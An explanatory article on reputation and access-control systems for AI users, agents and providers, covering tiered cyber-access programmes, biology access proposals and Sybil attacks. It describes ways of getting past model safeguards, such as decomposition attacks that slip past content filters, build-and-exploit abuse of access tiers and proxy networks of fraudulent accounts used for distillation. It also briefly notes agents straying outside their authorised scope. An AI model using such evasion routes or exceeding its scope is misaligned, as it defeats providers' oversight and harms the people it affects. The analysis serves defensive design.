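# Reputation systems for AI users and model providers, and how they are gamed

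## What a reputation system does and whom it scores in AI

A reputation system collects reports of past conduct, combines them and uses the result to guide future dealings. Familiar examples are the star ratings of online sellers and the ratings that drivers and passengers give each other after a ride. AI companies, researchers and standards writers now propose or run similar systems that score AI users, the software agents built on AI models, the models themselves and the companies that supply them. Most knowledge of how reputation systems work and how people cheat them comes from online marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks.

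The rated party is whoever or whatever the system scores, and a rater is anyone who reports on the rated party. The track record is the stored history of conduct from which the system computes the score.

### From conduct to score and back

A reputation system turns reports of past conduct into a score that others use to decide how to deal with someone, and the prospect of those decisions influences how that person behaves. For example, if a seller ships a parcel late and the buyer reports it, the system adds the report to the seller's record and lowers the score. The next buyer sees the lower score and offers less or goes elsewhere. A seller who expects this will ship the next parcel on time.

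In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009) divide the middle of this loop into a formula that sets which events count and by how much, a calculation that may be run by one company or by many computers together, and a way to deliver the result to the people who need it. The reports can come from human raters or from automatic measurements, such as a log of failed file transfers. They judge the whole system by how accurately the score predicts the quality of the next interaction.

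According to *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000), a reputation system works only if rated parties last long enough to expect future dealings, somebody collects and distributes feedback, and people use that feedback when they decide whom to trust. Each of these conditions can fail separately. For instance, a seller may return under a new name, or buyers may never look at the ratings.

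The loop informs strangers about the party they are dealing with, and it punishes misconduct by reducing the offender's future business. Information helps with what economists call adverse selection, where sellers differ in some lasting quality that buyers cannot see. Punishment helps with moral hazard, where a seller chooses each time whether to cheat. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) address both problems in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, writing that reputations can "deter moral hazard and discourage entry by bad types".

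Tadelis's *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* gives an example of a trade in which both problems appear. A buyer values an item at $25, the price is $15, and shipping costs the seller $5. After the buyer pays, an honest seller ships the item and each side gains $10, while an opportunistic seller keeps the $15 and sends nothing. If p is the probability that the seller is honest, a one-off purchase is worth the risk only when 10p − 15(1 − p) ≥ 0, that is, when p is at least 0.6.

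Now let the seller trade once a month for two months, and let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next month. A seller who cheats at once gets $15 and no second sale. A seller who ships the first item gets $10 now and can still cheat for $15 next month. That is worth 10 + 15δ dollars today, which is more than $15 whenever δ is above one third, so in that case even a crook ships the first item. Even a buyer who assumes that every crook will cheat immediately can accept a lower p, because a bad first trade ends the relationship while a good one leads to another. The lowest acceptable p falls from 0.6 to 15/(25 + 10δ), or about 0.43 for a buyer who values next month as much as this one. This also works with a different buyer each month, provided that later buyers can see the record.

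The crook in the example still cheats in month two, and the clean first month was part of the plan. The better the threat of punishment works on crooks, the less a clean record reveals about who is honest. A designer therefore has to know whether deterring cheating or identifying who is honest matters more in the case at hand.

The punishment is also indirect. A contract imposes a sanction on the party that breaks it, but Kuwabara (2015) points out in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* that a bad rating pays the victim nothing and hurts the offender only if other people see it and act on it.

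### What a good name was worth on eBay

The founding example is eBay, the auction site that opened in September 1995. Its users were mostly strangers, and *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) cites a five-month data set in which 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once. Trades had no formal contractual guarantee, and buyers normally paid before receiving the goods. Instead, eBay offered its Feedback Forum, where the buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after each auction and add a one-line comment. The site subtracted the number of distinct users who had left a negative rating from the number who had left a positive one, and showed the result on every listing.

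Many researchers tried to estimate from sales data what a good score was worth, and their answers disagreed. Sellers with high scores also tend to write better listings and answer questions faster, so sales data alone cannot easily isolate the effect of the score. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the first randomised field experiment on an internet reputation system, which was designed to avoid this problem. One of the team, John Swanson, dealt in vintage postcards on eBay and had a net score above 2,000 with a single negative. He opened seven new seller identities with no feedback. Over twelve weeks he listed 200 matched pairs of postcard lots, with one lot in each pair randomly assigned to his established name and the other to a new one. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same starting price and the same service.

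Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established identity, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. Swanson sold 63% of the lots he listed under that name and 56% of those he listed under the new ones. The 8.1% estimate has a 95% interval from just under zero to roughly 18%, and it is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test (p = 0.044). Bidders who had already left feedback for Swanson made up 24% of the bidder-lot combinations under his own name and 11% under the new names, so some of the premium may be due to the loyalty of people who already knew him rather than to his public score.

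In a smaller follow-up, the researchers bought lots from three of the new identities, left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described, and then compared 35 further pairs from sellers with and without such complaints. Unexpectedly, they found no measurable difference, although so small a sample could have missed a modest one. Buyers had reason to care about complaints, because in earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and one neutral or negative rating later got another on 2.5% of their sales, against 0.71% for sellers with no neutral or negative ratings. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never read the comments and looked only at the net score, which one complaint among a dozen compliments hardly changes. This fits Cabral and Hortaçsu's finding that the percentage of negative feedback began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying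 it in 2003.

Swanson gave every customer the same good service, so the 8.1% measures what buyers pay for a good name, not whether the prospect of earning it keeps other sellers honest. To settle that, the team would have needed to know the profit from cheating, how many sales it takes to build a strong score, and how often a seller can cheat before destroying it. Some of the research that Tadelis surveys comes closer. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that a seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it, a noticeable punishment. Ratings also inform buyers. After the Chinese auction site Eachnet introduced them in 2001, sellers with good histories began to sell more products in more regions, and the link between a good history and repeat custom weakened because strangers could now see what only past customers had known.

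### Four rated parties in AI

On eBay the rated party was a person or a small shop. In AI it could be any of four parties, which differ a good deal in who can observe their conduct.

A user account belongs to a person or organisation that sends requests to a model. Its rater is nearly always the provider, the company that develops the model or serves it to others, because hardly anyone else sees the requests. Automated filters flag suspicious requests, and staff review some of them. The provider then uses the result to decide whether to warn or suspend the account or, in current access programmes, whether to open an access tier, which is a level of model capability or of relaxed safeguards reserved for approved users. One company writes the reports, computes the score and acts on it, and the account holder may never see any of this. Rival providers normally don't see it either, so a suspended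 user can switch to another provider. Ratings were also hard to carry between early online marketplaces. Amazon at first let its users import their eBay ratings but stopped after eBay protested that the ratings were its property, as Resnick and colleagues recounted in 2000.

An agent is software that uses a model to act on someone's behalf, for example by booking travel or ordering supplies. The person it works for can rate it, and so can the shops, websites and other agents it deals with. The next shop relies on the score to decide whether to accept an order that no human has confirmed. Blame is harder to place than with a human seller, since a bad order may come from the model, the firm that configured the agent or the customer's instructions. Some writers argue that an agent cannot hold a reputation at all.

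A model version is one release of a model. Users rate it by voting for the better of two answers, developers by reporting failures, and outside testers by publishing what they found. Businesses rely on these ratings when they choose what to build on. Several companies may host the same downloadable model, some of them in a compressed form, so a complaint about poor answers may be about the host rather than the model. Amazon has an older version of this problem, since some of its reviews are about the product and others about the seller, and Tadelis warns platforms to keep the two apart.

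Providers usually outlast their models and many of their customers' accounts, so they are the natural candidates for a reputation in the sense of the 2000 article. Customers rate them on reliability and support. Auditors, journalists and regulators look at whether a company reported an incident promptly or kept its published commitments. Corporate buyers and governments rely on these judgements when they sign contracts. But there are few large providers, and their lapses vary so much in kind that anyone scoring them has far fewer comparable events to count than eBay had.

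### Scores, identity checks, certificates and test results

Reputation is different from other grounds for trust, such as a verified identity. Airbnb, the home-rental site, verifies the identity of hosts and guests and separately lets them rate each other after a stay. The identity check doesn't show whether a guest will leave the flat clean, but it keeps the guest's ratings attached to them, because they cannot easily return as somebody else.

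A certificate is an examiner's statement that a person or thing met some standard on a certain date. Certificates and identity checks are both credentials, which show who someone is or what they are qualified to do, rather than how they have behaved. A certificate can partly replace a reputation, because a buyer who trusts the grader has less need to trust the seller. Among the studies that Resnick and colleagues review, Jin and Kato found that negative feedback reduced a sports card's chance of selling unless a professional had graded the card, and Dewally and Ederington found that a seller's reputation mattered most for comic books without a professional grade. The "Top Rated" badge that eBay awards to sellers who meet a set of criteria resembles a certificate, but in so far as the criteria concern past sales, it is a reputation score with only two values.

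A benchmark result measures what a model can do on a fixed set of tasks under test conditions, whereas a reputation score summarises how a party has dealt with others. One does not always predict the other, as Jin and Kato showed when they bought baseball cards on eBay and had professionals grade them. By Tadelis's account, sellers with good ratings were less likely to send a counterfeit or nothing at all, but their genuine cards were no better in quality than those from lower-rated sellers. Likewise, a model's high mark on a coding test is no evidence that its provider admits outages.

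### How people game a score

Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, distinguish trustworthiness, a quality a party really has, from reputation, the collective perception of that quality. Gaming a reputation system means making a party's reputation differ from its trustworthiness, and there are some standard ways to do this.

Sybil identities are multiple identities that one actor secretly controls. In the postcard experiment, a harmless case, Swanson ran eight seller names at once. Each new name had its own email address and page design, and no bidder wrote to say they had noticed the connection. A dishonest trader can similarly invent buyers to praise the trader's own shop or criticize a competitor's.

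Collusion means that raters and rated parties coordinate to raise or lower scores. It doesn't require fake identities, since real sellers can buy trinkets from one another and leave glowing comments. Checking that a sale took place doesn't help much either. Hoffman and colleagues observe that colluders can stage real transactions and produce verifiable praise faster than honest people do. On Alibaba's marketplace in China, the practice grew into a trade, with a central market where sellers could buy fake reputations.

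Whitewashing is dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. This was easy on eBay, where anybody could register again and start from zero. Whitewashing also causes the cold start problem, which is how to treat a newcomer with no track record. eBay put a sunglasses icon beside new members' names for their first thirty days, but shoppers could not tell from it whether a seller was a beginner or a cheat who had registered again. Resnick and colleagues concluded in 2000 that newcomers have to face a disadvantage, either an entry fee or worse prices for a while, since otherwise people could escape a bad record without penalty. This may partly explain the discount that Swanson suffered under his new names.

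In a build-and-exploit attack, someone behaves well until their score is high and then uses it for one profitable abuse. For example, a seller ships fifty phone cases without a fault, then takes payment for ten laptops and disappears. The crook in the two-month example above has the same plan. A plain count of ratings lets the seller build the score with inexpensive goods, because a phone case earns as much credit as a laptop. Dellarocas describes how a cheat can then start again under another name, which is called whitewashing. A seller on eBay at least has future sales to lose. Someone whose user account gives access to dangerous model capabilities may have wanted only the one abuse, and a lower score afterwards would not deter them.

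## Deciding which users are scored and what the score unlocks

Since a low score can come too late to prevent serious harm, AI companies try to sort users before giving them access to a risky capability. They do this mostly in cybersecurity, because the skills a security team uses to find and fix flaws in its own software also let criminals exploit flaws in other people's. For this reason, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available Claude models block most cyber work. Defenders face the same blocks as attackers, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now let approved users past some of the blocks.

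Applicants can support a request for access with a credential, a track record or a statement of what they will use the model for. Current programmes rely mainly on credentials and stated purposes, and use conduct mostly as grounds for revoking access.

### The tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could look for flaws in important software. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic vetted other security professionals through its Cyber Verification Program, which had one level of access until the company split it into three on 6 October. OpenAI had opened two tiers of its own programme, Daybreak, on 10 August.

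The table draws on OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testers and red teams attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An exploit is code that uses such a weakness.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work | No published limit | None published |
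| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus specialist cyber models | No published limit | None published |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
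| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

The step from Blue to Red is much larger than the step from ordinary access to Blue. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's launch test of how often its models answered advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one working attack or getting around a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0% under Red. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses, and OpenAI trained the specialist version to refuse less. OpenAI wrote the test itself, and the test counts answers without judging their quality. Even so, a gap this large means Blue gives almost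 no help with the most dangerous tasks.

OpenAI has since changed what each tier unlocks as its models have improved. Blue now reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Even organisations with Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November. Anthropic offers the same model families in every tier and varies the safeguards. It prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

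Anthropic counts every administrator of a customer's account as a seat. An organisation that exceeds its seat limit loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit. In the two upper tiers, an organisation can add only people from the team named in its application.

### What applicants have to show

For Daybreak Blue, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. Organisations describe their cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive work they want to do. OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It doesn't define "trust verification", which could include an account's past use. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

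Anthropic's Defense Access requires a government photo ID or business registration, a description of the applicant's security work, and a promise to follow certain account-security rules. The description can affect what approval unlocks. In September 2026, when there was still only one access level, Anthropic's email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) told a successful applicant that the company had adjusted its safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described".

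Red Team Access requires more, and the evidence depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation from a body like CREST or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last twelve months. A company's in-house red team can submit its security certificates and a redacted report of an earlier test. All applicants for this tier must also attest to controls, including background checks. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each organisation together, and applicants must show that they are allowed to test the critical systems in question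 and that Red Team Access is not enough.

Some of these items, such as a client reference or an old test report, are a limited track record. A CVE credit is also slight evidence of good conduct, since the finder reported the flaw. But these items mainly show that the applicant is competent and the business is real. None shows how the applicant behaves with a powerful model and few safeguards.

Once users are approved, their access depends on their conduct. Anthropic normally requires customers to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. OpenAI also monitors approved users, and it withdraws an individual's approval if the account no longer meets the security rules. The person must then fix the problem and repeat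 the identity check, with no guarantee of approval.

Neither company publishes a score or a rule by which careful use earns a higher tier. An earlier October version of Anthropic's programme page listed five factors behind a refusal: the nature of the work; whether Anthropic can verify the organisation; the legal environment and the risk that access could leak or be compelled; who the work is ultimately for; and the tier requested. Organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers could expect more caution. An applicant's past use of Claude was not among the five factors, and the page no longer includes the list.

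### Two applicants for the same capability

Suppose a lone security researcher and a firm with 60 testers both want a model that will write working exploits, so they can prove how dangerous the flaws they find are.

The researcher applies to Anthropic with a passport, perhaps a selfie and a description of the work, and may get an answer in two days or sooner. AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher's site, describes a block in the morning and an approval in the afternoon, when there was only one level of access. Approval now gives the researcher Defense Access, which includes help with checking whether a flaw is real but not with developing exploits. Individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access.

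The researcher could set up a company. A recent CVE credit in the company's name might be enough, but credits the researcher earned personally would not match the name on the application. The route for small firms requires two certified testers, and a one-person company has at most one. The company would also have to use devices it controls, limit outgoing network traffic and attest to a background check on its founder.

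The firm submits its CREST accreditation, attests to the same controls and waits two weeks or more for approval. It can use Defense Access while it waits. Once approved, it can give all 60 testers seats as long as it has no more than 15 other administrators. To use Claude on client work, it needs a second approval, which takes about another week. Clients may receive only finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed.

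At OpenAI, the researcher can apply for Blue and the firm for Red. A few individuals have Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for an exception. Based on figures from the August launch, the researcher would get answers to about 2% of advanced requests and the firm to 95%.

Suppose that the researcher has reported flaws responsibly for ten years and has used Defense Access for a year without a warning, while the firm's application named a tester it hired last month. The tester gets the exploit tools as soon as an administrator assigns a seat, but the researcher's clean year brings no promotion under the published rules. This can reasonably be defended, because the firm has checked the tester's background, can dismiss them, and stands to lose its clients and its own access if the tester misuses the model. Nobody is accountable for the researcher in that way. Still, the rules require the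 researcher to have an employer, even though the provider wants to know whether the researcher can be trusted.

### Proposals for users of biology and cyber models

Several proposals would change which evidence counts. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes basing access almost entirely on credentials. The provider sorts sensitive knowledge into categories and sets a check for each. In the biology example, anyone can ask for basic knowledge, but questions about gene-editing protocols require identification, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When a classifier detects a restricted category in an answer, the system looks up the user's credentials and then answers, logs the exchange more closely or refuses. Wybitul gives little weight to stated purposes because an attacker can easily make one up in the chat.

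The scheme is partly a response to decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a plainly harmful question into innocent-looking ones that a content filter passes one by one. Getting a certificate is harder than writing a clever prompt. Wybitul considers a crude rule that requires verification for every query about pathogens, and estimates from Anthropic's published usage data that it would affect only 0.85% of queries. Most of those queries probably come from the same small group of biologists and medical workers, who would bear most of the burden. None of the content-sorting methods Wybitul describes has been tested for this use.

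In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) also take users' conduct into account. They model their scheme on the rules under which banks identify customers and watch for suspicious payments, and apply it to AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. First, a university or company vouches for its researcher, and the tool's host decides which institutions to trust. Then software screens the outputs for similarity to known pathogens. Finally, the host monitors each user over months and compares what they do with what they said they would do. If a user generates sequences resembling viral proteins, a reviewer can approve them if the user has declared an influenza vaccine project, but would look more closely if the user had claimed to study mitochondria.

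In this scheme the host can check a user's stated purpose against later behaviour. Institutions also have a record, and one that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the tools may lose access for everyone there. Hosts would share a list of excluded users so that a banned user could not switch to a competitor. Only a human reviewer could suspend anyone, but Feldman and colleagues leave review times and appeals to each host, which is a serious gap once several hosts act on the same list.

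Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, base the checks on how dangerous the tool is and how people access it. They define four risk levels. To download a model at the second level, a user needs a verifiable contact and an affiliation, such as an institutional email address. At the third level, the user also has to give stronger proof of identity and show that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications. At the fourth, they need a specific project, which the host can check against grant documents or with a colleague. If people can use the model only through the host's servers, the requirements drop by one level, because the host can watch the queries and keep its guardrails in place. Once a user downloads the model, the host can no longer monitor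 or score their conduct. A reputation system therefore requires hosting, and Feldman and colleagues concede that their scheme cannot work for openly released models.

The US government faces a similar selection problem. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them, and to choose those partners together with the government. The order rules out a mandatory licence. It doesn't define who qualifies as a trusted partner, as the law firm A&O Shearman also points out in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

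A memo that appears with the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes that the US standards institute, NIST, publish criteria for selecting partners for early access to a model. A partner would have to show that it has contributed to critical infrastructure, have a specific use for early access, have enough security to protect the model, provide a public benefit that matches its commercial gain, and log its use. Partners could not be selected on the basis of a commercial relationship with the developer, and the government would re-evaluate them periodically. The re-evaluation could consider a partner's conduct if someone reads the logs.

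The table sorts the programmes and proposals by the evidence they use.

| Scheme | Credential | Stated purpose | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak | Identity or organisation checks | Intended use | Monitoring after approval |
| Cyber Verification Program | ID, business registration, certificates, accreditation | Description of security work | Some past work for Red Team Access; violations can end access |
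| Wybitul | ID or a certificate for each category | Hardly used | Possible restrictions after repeat violations |
| Feldman and colleagues | An institution's endorsement | Declared research use | Behaviour over time; the institution's compliance history |
| Carter and Butchello | Affiliation, ID, publications | Reason or project at higher risk levels | Flags for unusual queries on hosted tools |
| Federation of American Scientists | Security capacity | Specific use for early access | Past contribution, usage logs, periodic re-evaluation |

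### What a record of conduct would add

A credential usually stays the same after its holder abuses their access, but a record of conduct changes with each month of use, so it could support responses between full access and none. If a user's requests drift away from their declared work, the provider could move them down a tier or send more of their requests to a reviewer. It could also give someone without an employer or a certificate a limited trial of a higher tier, which would help the lone researcher in the example.

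How much the record reveals depends on how differently honest and malicious users behave. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 approved users are malicious, and that within a year monitoring flags half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest users. These figures are illustrative, as neither company publishes its own. The system then flags 50 malicious users and 4,995 honest ones, so about one flagged user in 100 is malicious. That is ten times the starting rate, which is high enough to justify having a person review the account but far too low to justify closing it automatically. Among users with a clean year, about one in 1,900 is malicious, compared with one in 1,000 at the start.

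A patient attacker would eliminate even that improvement. If malicious users send exactly the requests that honest testers send until they attack, a year without misuse is equally likely in both groups and doesn't help the provider tell them apart. This is the build-and-exploit attack again, with routine log analysis in place of phone cases. A designer can reduce the problem by giving credit only for conduct at the level of risk in question, so that a year of log analysis would not count towards access to exploit development. But newcomers to the higher tier would then have no relevant record, so someone would have to admit them on other grounds.

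The record would also contain the mistakes of whoever writes it. Both companies warn that their systems may still block legitimate work by approved users. If every block lowered a score, researchers with unusual but lawful projects would score lower than those who do routine work.

### For and against graded access

The best argument for graded access is that without it a provider must answer both defenders and attackers, refuse both, or guess from the wording which is which. Wybitul argues that where a model would otherwise refuse, verification can't leave legitimate users worse off, because they can either accept the refusal or prove who they are and get an answer. The 1.5% completion rate for ordinary users suggests that advanced exploit work is such a case. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed its Astra model days before launching the tiers, after the model reached critical hacking abilities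 in testing. For some models, the alternative to graded access may therefore be that nobody outside the company gets them.

Defenders also seem to gain a lot. OpenAI quotes a security firm's technology chief, who reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks. OpenAI chose that customer, and the 10,000 flaws reported for Project Glasswing are Anthropic's count of its own partners' results, so we can't use either figure to estimate how much an average defender gains. Still, they make it hard to argue that refusing everybody does little harm.

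Wybitul's argument depends on the provider checking only requests it would otherwise have refused. Once the checks exist, a provider can also require them for questions that everyone could ask before. Wybitul accepts this drawback and defends it in pathogen biology on the grounds that only a small share of queries is affected. The argument also assumes that the checks keep attackers out, since a verified attacker gets more help than an anonymous one used to.

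Opponents say the gate favours established companies. Project Glasswing's first group included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). An earlier government programme, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, never published clear membership criteria and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security vendors. The Federation warns in its memo that early access could likewise let the government pick winners. Carter and Butchello worry that tests of legitimacy favour wealthy, established institutions over newer ones, especially in poorer countries. Daybreak isn't available in every region.

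This objection is partly about how the companies run the schemes, and they have begun to respond. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June included some in power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic has a route for small testing firms. Under *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. But this funding doesn't help individuals who cannot apply for the tier. Conduct scores might also make the problem worse if large customers built up long records first and newcomers started with none.

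Another objection is to the discretion providers have over access. Anthropic can withdraw access on its own judgement, and OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff can neither overturn a failed verification nor give details of the checks behind it. Providers have a reason to keep some details of their checks secret, because publishing them would help people pass dishonestly. That does not justify hiding the entry criteria, which a company can publish in specific terms while keeping its detection methods private, as Anthropic's evidence lists show. Users can also suffer from errors they did not make. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after finding a technical fault in its verification process, then apologised and asked them to apply again.

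The hardest objection to answer is that a verified user can still misuse the model. Feldman and colleagues admit that someone with a genuine position could use a tool legitimately while slowly collecting knowledge for a harmful project, and that monitoring may miss it. A hostile state could also set up a front institution with the required documents. Verification at least gives investigators a name, which deters people who fear being caught but not those beyond the reach of the law.

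A user's good record also does not guarantee that the model will behave. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards bring risks from misalignment, where the model acts against its developer's or user's intentions, as well as from misuse. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the company's newest specialist model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. If an agent strays outside that scope anyway, the violation will appear in the log under the account of a tester who may have done nothing wrong.

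## Tying each score to one person or firm

A provider attaches a score to an account but wants the score to describe whoever controls the account. Someone who opens fifty accounts has fifty records, each of which may look harmless, and can keep using the other forty-nine if the provider closes one. Where users rate each other, the same person can also write fifty reviews. To score conduct, the provider therefore needs to know which accounts belong to the same person or firm.

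### Douceur's result

The theory comes from peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share files or storage without a central operator. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a computer in such a network can tell if two strangers are different participants. He called the real participants "entities" and the names they present "identities." An honest entity presents one identity, and a dishonest one presents as many as it can.

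Douceur assumed a network in which every message arrives, nobody can jam the connection, and cryptography prevents an attacker from forging someone else's identity. These assumptions strengthen the result, since an attack that works under them will also work in a worse network. He also assumed that no trusted authority vouches that different identities belong to different entities.

Without an authority, a computer can test newcomers itself or accept the word of identities it already trusts. The test must use up a limited resource, so that one entity can't pass it while posing as two. For example, the computer can give each newcomer a puzzle that takes a lot of calculation, or make each one store a large file of random data.

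Suppose the weakest honest participant can barely pass one such test, and an attacker has 1,000 times as much computing power. The attacker can then pass 1,000 tests and get at least 1,000 identities. A harder test doesn't help, because it would shut out the weakest honest participant. The test limits the attacker even this much only if everyone takes it at the same moment. If newcomers can arrive one at a time, the attacker can reuse the same computers to pass the test under any number of names. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored file, but honest participants must then give up most of their storage permanently.

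Vouching has the same weakness. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, an attacker with five accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. If 1,000 honest participants test newcomers at different times, an attacker no stronger than the weakest of them can also collect 200 identities by presenting a different name to each group of five. Douceur concluded that resource tests work only when participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all newcomers at once, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of failures in the system. He considered these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

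A sign-up fee is also a resource test. It works better than a puzzle when newcomers arrive one at a time, because an attacker cannot spend the same $20 twice, but the attacker can still open as many accounts as they can afford. Requiring a payment card sets no limit if one card can open any number of accounts.

A trusted authority avoids the result by giving each entity one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes this as the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but adds that Douceur offers no way to ensure that each entity gets only one. In practice, the authority must check this manually or in person, and must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

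An AI provider can be the authority for its own accounts, but it will usually rely on someone else's records, such as a passport office's or a bank's. Douceur warned designers to keep this reliance in mind, because an unrelated change can remove the protection. For example, one storage system of his day identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature would have undone much of the central address allocation it relied on.

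### How Anthropic found 24,000 fraudulent accounts

AI companies now face Sybil identities on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

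The developers gained access to Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to models. These services spread requests over many accounts, at Anthropic and on the cloud platforms that host Claude, so when Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

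Hardly any of this would have shown up in a single account's score. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which an honest customer might well do. Anthropic noticed the prompt because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and other metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half of that traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Moonshot was harder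 to identify as a single operation because it used several types of account.

These figures are Anthropic's own count of what its competitors did, and they cover only the operations it caught. A network with separate cards, varied prompts and no staff profiles to match might not appear in them. So the clues can help identify careless operators, but we can't tell from them what share of all fraudulent accounts Anthropic finds.

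After the February cases, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters had used most, but the attacks continued. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives Anthropic's figures for a campaign it attributed to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The campaign involved 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, and at its peak more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million a day. Each account then averaged about 850 exchanges a day, more than the average account in the February cases sent in total.

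### The owners behind Moltbook's agents

Agents are even easier to multiply than user accounts. Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment, vote and earn karma, a simple reputation score. In January 2026 the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the roughly 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The site didn't limit how fast people could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. It also couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

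The 17,000 are also accounts, so the number of people may be even lower. A firm might reasonably use a separate agent for each customer, so running 88 agents isn't misconduct. The damage comes when a site counts them as 88 independent voices. To avoid this, the site can record each agent's conduct separately but cap the combined votes and privileges of one owner's agents.

That remedy requires somebody to keep the list of owners. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. Moltbook could have kept a proper list, and so could a marketplace with agreed rules. In an open environment nobody is responsible for keeping one, so Douceur's result applies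 fully.

### What an identity adds to the cost of an exchange

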